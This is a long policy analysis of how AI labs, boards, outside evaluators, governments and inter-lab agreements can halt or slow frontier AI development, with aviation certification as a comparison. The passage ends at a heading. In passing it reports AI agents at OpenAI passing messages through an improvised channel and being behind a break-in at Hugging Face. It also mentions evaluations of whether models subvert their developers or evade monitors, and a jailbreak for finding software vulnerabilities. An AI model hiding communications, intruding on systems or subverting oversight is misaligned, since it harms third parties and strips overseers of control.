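The strongest power in the table is the power to replace the people in charge, which OpenAI's board used in November 2023 to dismiss Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a founder and director, had spent months gathering evidence. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the board was not confident it was well enough informed to make decisions, according to Courthouse News. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme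 concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

Altman's dismissal was legally effective, but it lasted less than a week. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, testified that she had sometimes found him deceptive, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. She feared the company would fall apart. California Insider reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to create an AI project for Altman, Greg Brockman and any employees who left. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted to protect its investment. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

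The directors could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make anyone stay and work for the replacement. Staff and computing power might have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have overseen them. A board that halted scaling for a long time would face the same threat, because the halt would put employees' shares and investors' plans at risk. Delaying one model for a few weeks puts much less at risk, which may be why Kolter's committee met no pushback.

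The crisis is an imperfect test because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, not a particular model. A board that published evidence of a dangerous training run might get more support from staff. Opinion inside OpenAI may also have changed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees have signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Even so, a board that plans to stop a programme needs to prepare its explanation and win the support of key staff before it votes.

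### Five checks of real authority

Whether a body can use its formal powers depends on its legal duty, its information, its staff, its power to remove executives, and its financial independence. OpenAI's committee is stronger on legal duty, while Anthropic's Trust is stronger on the power to remove executives and on financial independence. Both have weaknesses in information and staff.

**Legal duty.** Suppose that delaying a model for two months would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe but cost $2 billion in sales. OpenAI's directors must disregard the shareholders' loss. Anthropic's directors may weigh it against the public benefit, so they can choose the delay but don't have to. Anthropic warns investors that it may give up profitable opportunities for its mission. OpenAI's directors could get around their rule by arguing that the $2 billion serves the mission by paying for research.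 California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to court, but a judge would find it hard to tell that argument from an ordinary concern for profit.

Kolter receives whatever OpenAI tells its company directors, which doesn't help if executives withhold something or don't know it themselves. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, a team had noticed in May, two months earlier, that agents were exchanging messages through an improvised channel, but didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

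Executives can also keep a model away from its reviewers. Murati testified that Altman once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board, which was separate from Kolter's committee. Employees are the obvious alternative source of information. But in October 2026, Korbak and two other safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee that the company's handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of an employment dispute, but a committee that depends on staff to raise concerns should want to know whether it is true.

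Anthropic gives its board and the Trust each Risk Report along with internal criticism of it. It also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to mislead the trustees without someone noticing. The board receives a quarterly update on alleged breaches of the scaling policy, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to send these updates to the Trust.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those the coalition could identify work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so the coalition may be reading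 too much into his answer.

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, describes the committee as governing safety "across all of OpenAI", and presented Christiano's appointment as a way to strengthen it by adding someone willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano fits that description. On joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He and Kolter can question OpenAI's researchers as equals, but two experts with other jobs cannot check the safety case for every large training run.

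If the committee lacks analysts, it is because the Foundation has not insisted on them. The California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

Anthropic's policy provides no staff for the Trust. The trustees can get expert help by requesting an external review, but Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trustees' approval, and a review takes weeks. That may be soon enough for a decision about the programme, but probably not for a release due in a few days.

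The OpenAI Foundation can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano, the two who serve only the Foundation, would need the votes of four of those nine to remove any of the others from the company's board. Not For Private Gain had complained in early September that OpenAI still lacked the required second director who served only the nonprofit. Christiano's appointment a few days later met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but didn't change the balance much.

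Anthropic's trustees don't have this problem, because they can replace a majority of the board without any director's consent. That makes the Trust the stronger body in a long conflict over scaling. The Trust would still need new directors willing to dismiss a founder, and the other founders and the staff could react as OpenAI's did in 2023.

**Financial independence.** Several OpenAI directors have business interests that depend on the company. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when Kolter took over. A director who owns part of a chip supplier has a personal reason to favour buying more computing power, and a lab commits itself to scaling largely through such purchases. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026,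 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised their experience leading institutions through technological change.

The Foundation has its own conflict of interest because it owns about a quarter of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at nearly $200 billion. A pause that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would cost the Foundation about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it planned to spend on charitable work in a year. Anthropic's trustees face no such loss, because the Trust's shares pay nothing and Anthropic designed the arrangement to give them no financial interest in the company. The directors they elect must still consider shareholders' interests.

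## What evaluators, governments and agreements between labs can decide

People outside the labs can now learn a good deal about what a lab is doing, and a few can affect a release, but hardly anyone can affect whether the lab builds its next model. No government has publicly stopped a training run. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 can study models and publish conclusions, but they have no veto. California requires large labs to publish safety rules and follow them. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users.

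### Evaluators at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on one model at a time, on the lab's terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, but its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's write-up before publication.

Investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face were short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit got two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

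Amodei's proposal of 12 September was meant to fix both problems. He wanted leading labs to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic began doing this on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

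Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment. It withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and, in most cases, the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR can publish its views on the level of risk, on incidents and on Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require cuts within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

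Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's case for training a model is weak, but Anthropic can still train it. No law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that, until companies settle and publish their commitments, such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

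Still, the access could matter for the programme decision, because the evaluators can watch how Anthropic trains, monitors and uses its models between releases. Continuous access should also make their work more timely. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report, by which time Anthropic had released another model. Six people who already know the systems could comment while a decision is still open, though nothing obliges Anthropic to wait for them.

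Deep access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that can see inside several labs is an obvious target. Anthropic's agreement addresses part of this risk by keeping the six's work hidden even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

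### OpenAI's narrower assessments

Altman called Amodei's idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, sets out the terms, which differ considerably between assessors.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, is sending six people for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models,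 will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

METR's assignment comes closest to a programme decision because it concerns a training run that later models may be based on. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope, and it can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the records of OpenAI's monitors. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce may get closer to release approval in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to carry out a second assessment that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

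OpenAI's publication terms are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

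Mother Jones adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they talk to. Zvi welcomes the agreements and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they fall well short of what Altman promised. He thinks the most important omission is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That leaves a serious gap for anyone trying to judge how OpenAI makes decisions, because the assessors will study models and safeguards but won't find out whether the Safety Advisory Group objected to a release or what evidence executives saw before restarting a run.

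Outside assessors also need the freedom to decide what to examine, and OpenAI still makes most of those decisions itself. OpenAI can reply that this is only a first phase, and that short, well-defined projects produce clearer findings than an open invitation to look around. The reply has some force, because an assessor with four months to study one training run may well learn more about that run than a team spread across the company would.

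### Legal duties on the model and on the company

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect society as a whole, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

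| Law | Duties that attach to a model | Duties that attach to the company | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model by the time of release | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
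| New York, RAISE Act | Similar report at release | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Assess systemic risks; send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release | Maintain a safety framework; assign responsibility for risk; report serious incidents | Demand information; evaluate the model; restrict, withdraw or recall it; fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

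Neither California's law nor New York's requires an official to approve a model. New York's legislature first voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban when they rewrote the act to resemble California's. Both laws require a company to follow the framework it wrote for itself. A lab in California can lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

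California requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. An official who reads those explanations alongside the developer's summaries of risks from internal use could track a lab's progress between releases. But the state can't order the lab to slow down, and a $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions on chips.

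California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years. It can make a company more careful about its next run, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in whether that run goes ahead.

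On paper, the European code goes further, because it covers development as well as release. Signatories promise not to continue developing a model, release it or use it unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. But the developer chooses the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. The Commission, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, can act firmly only against models on the European market. It is much less clear what it could do about a model that a lab in San Francisco keeps in-house.

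### Federal testing by consent

The US government has tested frontier models since the Biden administration, through an office in the Commerce Department. The office, originally the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it early access to their models. The agreements were voluntary, and no statute gave the office permanent legal standing.

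President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It has four main steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
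3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

All of this is voluntary for the companies. The order cites the president's general authority and no specific AI statute, and it rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Sacks also said the order would apply only to models with a meaningful step up in cyber ability.

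The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a developer declines to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. For scaling, the more important limit is that the procedure leads up to giving the model to someone else. A developer may ask for a determination about a model still under development, but a lab that kept its strongest model to itself would have no reason to start the procedure.

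### How Washington restricted releases anyway

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, his administration sent Anthropic a directive under export controls, the rules on what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals to Mythos 5, its strongest model, and to Fable 5, a more restricted version that it had released widely that week. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

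Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a "jailbreak" (a way around a safeguard) that could let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The complaint was awkward because two days earlier Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic replied that such a power should follow fair, fact-based rules. The objection is sound, because if a government withdraws a model without publishing its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or punishing a company it dislikes. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

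According to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. But the directive restricted only two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train their successors.

Officials also used requests, asking OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. By mid-July they were choosing which companies and agencies could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. That may be formally right, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products to an export order will take a request seriously.

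Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and can be challenged in court. Later events supported this criticism. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Large companies had seen it, but open-source developers had mostly been left out (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered. The administration then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement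 in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

In June the White House told the civilian testing office to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The office, which now has "superintelligence" in its name, has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the Associated Press that it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Some observers think this could bring the testing office more money and influence, but critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes.

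### The White House accord

The newest part of the federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerns companies more than models. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed it on 29 September. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains that nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method.

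CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the signatories agreed at their meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They aim to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, and have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date.

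The accord could strengthen the people inside a lab who want to slow down, by giving a board committee direct contact with an outside auditor. OpenAI already has such a committee. The change could be larger at Meta, whose chief executive controls the votes. But the accord attaches no consequence to a bad audit. A committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company doesn't have to delay a release or a training run until the problem is fixed.

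### Review each model, or audit the lab?

Supporters of government review want an official to examine each powerful model before release, with the authority to block the release. Anthropic asked for something similar in June. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill that would require evaluation of some models before deployment, and says Congress may want to consider whether voluntary testing is enough. Supporters can point to cars, which the government crash-tests so that the public need not rely on the manufacturer's word. Opponents, including Sacks, warn that an overzealous process would slow deployment and innovation.

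Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research, rather than on whether one of its models crossed a computing threshold. Developers can now improve a model greatly after the main training run, so such a threshold is an increasingly poor measure of danger. Rules for the whole company also cover internal use of models, security and staff conduct. In a separate proposal that year, Ball suggested that the government license private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

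Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a similar but compulsory plan. The government would accredit private organisations to work inside frontier labs, assess the labs' safety practices and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* includes her statement and a reply from Ball. Ball agreed that Congress must act and added that a federal law should override state laws on frontier development. He was responding only to her opening remarks, and did not endorse her proposal for auditors.

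METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a small example of an audit that isn't tied to a release. Participating companies supplied METR with their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess companies and to be repeated periodically, regardless of product launches. The companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

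Auditing the lab is better suited to deciding whether it keeps scaling, because auditors can examine work before release and follow a company from one model to the next. But auditors tend to check whether a company followed its procedures, and a lab can follow excellent procedures while building something nobody knows how to control. Unless the audit standard includes a condition under which the lab must stop, a clean audit shows only that the lab is well run. Someone would still have to examine the strongest models directly.

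### Limits shared between labs

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, made the company's case for an option to slow or pause AI work in a post (described in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*). They worried that AI may soon build its own successors and reduce people's role in the work. They asked for a mechanism that governments and developers could use together, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. By contrast, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, but the labs carried on.

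Amodei went further in September. He asked leading labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help. They would need waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. For agreements that include rivals such as China, he ranked four possibilities from the most to the least feasible:

1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
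2. Test models for dangerous abilities before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.
4. Slow AI development as a whole, or pause it.

The second is a form of release approval. The third and fourth are programme decisions, and Amodei expects them to be much harder to get.

OpenAI's leaders want further development to depend on evidence of safety. To that end, Pachocki calls for mandatory standards in "An Alien Mind", and Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability limits in November. Altman has also said that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

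Under OpenAI's shared capability limit, a lab that could produce its safety evidence quickly might move as fast as it liked, so the limit would work like a series of approvals applied earlier in a model's life. Amodei's speed limit would hold the lab back even if every model passed its tests. That would give researchers and governments time to notice problems that no test looked for, but it would also delay models that may be safe. The less someone trusts the tests, the more reason they have to prefer Amodei's plan.

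Many people in the AI industry support some kind of limit. According to Semafor, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, have signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which asks for technical and governance tools to "buy time to address emerging risks". The petition doesn't specify who would operate these tools.

### A ban, or no common limit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would take the decision away from the labs. According to a critical article in the magazine Reason that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of all the proposals here, it most directly addresses whether a lab may keep scaling, since it forbids building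 certain systems even if nobody releases them. Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that exists today. The bill's effect depends heavily on the list of traits, because a broad list would stop ordinary products and a narrow one would let a lab come very close to the forbidden system. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but Congress has passed neither measure.

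Trump, by contrast, supports rapid development and more data centres, and his accord leaves each company to decide how fast to move. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed it for Meta, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The case for this position is that companies understand their own systems better than officials do, and that rules that slow American firms could let China take the lead. Companies can also change a voluntary standard in weeks, while a statute may be out of date by the time it takes effect. The weakness of this position is that an accident would mostly harm people who have no part in the decision, and a company that sets its own pace will weigh their losses less carefully than its own.

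### Rivals, inspection and authority

Much of the disagreement is about what competitors would do. Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone applies to countries as well as labs, and Amodei concedes that China's cooperation would be hard to get. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that the coordination needed for a slowdown is "highly unrealistic" at present. She would rather governments hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit their access to electricity and water for data centres, both of which a country can do without China's consent.

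How much ground a lab loses when a rival breaks an agreement depends on whether the agreement was to pause or to slow down. Suppose an American lab has a hypothetical six-month lead over a foreign rival, and both normally progress at the same speed. If the American lab stops and the rival secretly continues, the lead is gone in six months. If the American lab instead halves its speed while the rival continues at full speed, the rival gains half a month's progress each month and takes a year to catch up. If both halve their speed, the American lab keeps its lead. Amodei's claim that a modest slowdown gives up little advantage is therefore reasonable, and this slowdown would also give inspectors twice as long as a pause to catch a cheat. They would have less time if the cheat's models sped up its own research, which is the situation a speed limit is meant to address.

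Inspection is also difficult. Clark and Favaro wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. They suggested that labs check on one another. Embedded evaluators are now the nearest thing to inspectors. OpenAI's restrictions matter here too, because a rival asked to match a slowdown at OpenAI would want someone inside the company who can choose what to look at and report it freely. No comparable evaluators are known to work inside Chinese labs.

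A speed limit would be easier to check if it applied to something countable, such as the computing power used in large runs. But better algorithms let a lab achieve more with the same chips, so the limit would need regular tightening. A limit on capability avoids this but would be harder to check, because the labs' tests have already failed to keep up with their models. Inspectors might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

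Even if everyone obeyed a limit, it could still be disputed who had the right to set it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objects that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful labs in one country set the standards and the speed for everybody. He argues that rules for such an important technology can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest, since rules written by larger competitors could hurt a smaller lab, but he is right about legitimacy. Altman answers that OpenAI welcomes a federal framework but needn't wait for one before acting on safety. That is a good reason for OpenAI to restrain itself, but it doesn't give OpenAI and Anthropic any authority to restrain others.

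Government control isn't automatically more democratic. The officials who restricted Fable 5 answered to an elected president, but they acted without published criteria, and the framework that followed is still secret. A statute could name an official, set the conditions for stopping a release or a training run, and let the company challenge the official's order in court. Labs would probably obey such an official even when they disagreed, which METR can't expect today. But Congress would have to specify how much risk the public should accept from a technology that changes several times a year, and so far it has left that judgement to the companies and the White House.

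## How aviation separates approval of a design, a factory and an aircraft

Before an American airliner can carry paying passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or someone acting for it, must approve the design, the factory, the individual aircraft and the airline. The FAA looks at different evidence for each approval and can withhold one without withdrawing the others. After an accident in January 2024, it also stopped Boeing from increasing the production rate of its best-selling aircraft. That is the closest parallel to an outside authority controlling the pace of an AI lab's whole programme, though the two cases differ in important ways.

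### Four certificates

A type certificate approves a design. As the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) explains, the manufacturer first presents its proposed aircraft, and the FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. The FAA can write special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer then plans how to show that the design meets each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, and the agency authorises and oversees flight tests before it issues the certificate.

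The two sides therefore settle what counts as a pass before the main tests begin. OpenAI also sets some test scores in advance, but it was still writing security requirements for its Astra models while it was holding them back.

A production certificate certifies that a manufacturer can make accurate copies of an approved design. The FAA first audits the company's quality system, including how it controls materials and oversees suppliers. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing". Because the FAA has confidence in the factory, it doesn't need to investigate the design again for every aircraft. The airworthiness certificate is the last stage of production and confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate.

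The airline needs its own approval, even if its aircraft are already approved. By law, the FAA issues an operating certificate when it finds, after an investigation, that the applicant has the right equipment and can operate safely. The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* describes a five-phase process. Officials assess the airline's procedures on paper and then watch staff carry them out, including in proving tests with a real aircraft. They aim to exclude any applicant that is unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and they review the airline periodically after certification.

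On 3 August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the design of the MAX 7, the smallest version of Boeing's 737 MAX, after almost a decade of review. It separately updated the record of which aircraft Boeing may produce. Boeing built and sold other versions of the MAX during the review. A regulator can therefore withhold approval from one design for years without stopping the programme, much as OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra and carried on with other models.

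### Reopening an approval

None of these approvals is final. According to GPO, the US government's publishing office, the FAA may re-examine an aircraft at any time. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable order to correct the problem. A directive can require an inspection or repair, or ground every affected aircraft.

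On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The next day, the FAA grounded aircraft with the same kind of plug. It gathered data from 40 inspections, and a board of safety experts then approved a detailed procedure for inspecting and repairing the 171 grounded aircraft. Each aircraft could return to service once it had passed inspection, according to the FAA (2024).

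The procedure restored the door plugs to their original design, which the FAA still considered safe. Investigators had found that bolts were missing after a repair job in a Boeing factory, as Fortune (2024) reported. Because the FAA approves designs and factories separately, it could leave the design approved and act against the factory.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX crashes

The FAA lets approved companies carry out some certification tasks on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has a unit that represents the FAA in this way and is supposed to be independent of the rest of the company. The case for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and that government inspectors can spend their time on the riskiest work rather than routine checks. The danger is that the people representing the regulator depend on the manufacturer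 for their salaries and careers.

The 737 MAX made that danger widely known. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest official account of what went wrong. The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and approved the first MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. Boeing had fitted larger engines that could make the aircraft unstable in some situations. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A fault in a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could activate MCAS when it wasn't needed.

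Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing was under pressure to match the competing Airbus A320neo. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Representative Rick Larsen, who led the House aviation subcommittee, said senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms to remind staff of production deadlines. The House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots, and many pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

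Delegation made these problems harder to catch. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's findings that Boeing employees with conflicting loyalties did work for the FAA, and that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Delegation can't explain everything, though, because Boeing had also made false assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and a government inspector with the same incomplete description of MCAS might have approved it too.

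Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its claim that the industry had captured the FAA is both a factual and a political judgement. But one of its most important arguments doesn't depend on that claim. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee accepted that the aircraft might have been compliant, but argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules were defective. An AI lab could likewise follow its safety framework fully and still cause harm because the framework is defective.

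The power to withdraw approval does little good if officials wait for certainty before using it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive but let the MAX keep flying, and it grounded the plane only after the second crash. The House committee's report called the risk analysis done between the crashes "gambling with the public's safety".

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* treats the MAX as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. That description understates the system's failure, since Boeing had a regulator with the legal power to ground its aircraft. An AI lab's internal reviewers, who answer to its chief executive, are less independent than Boeing's unit, which represents an agency that can withdraw the unit's authority.

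### What the 2020 law changed

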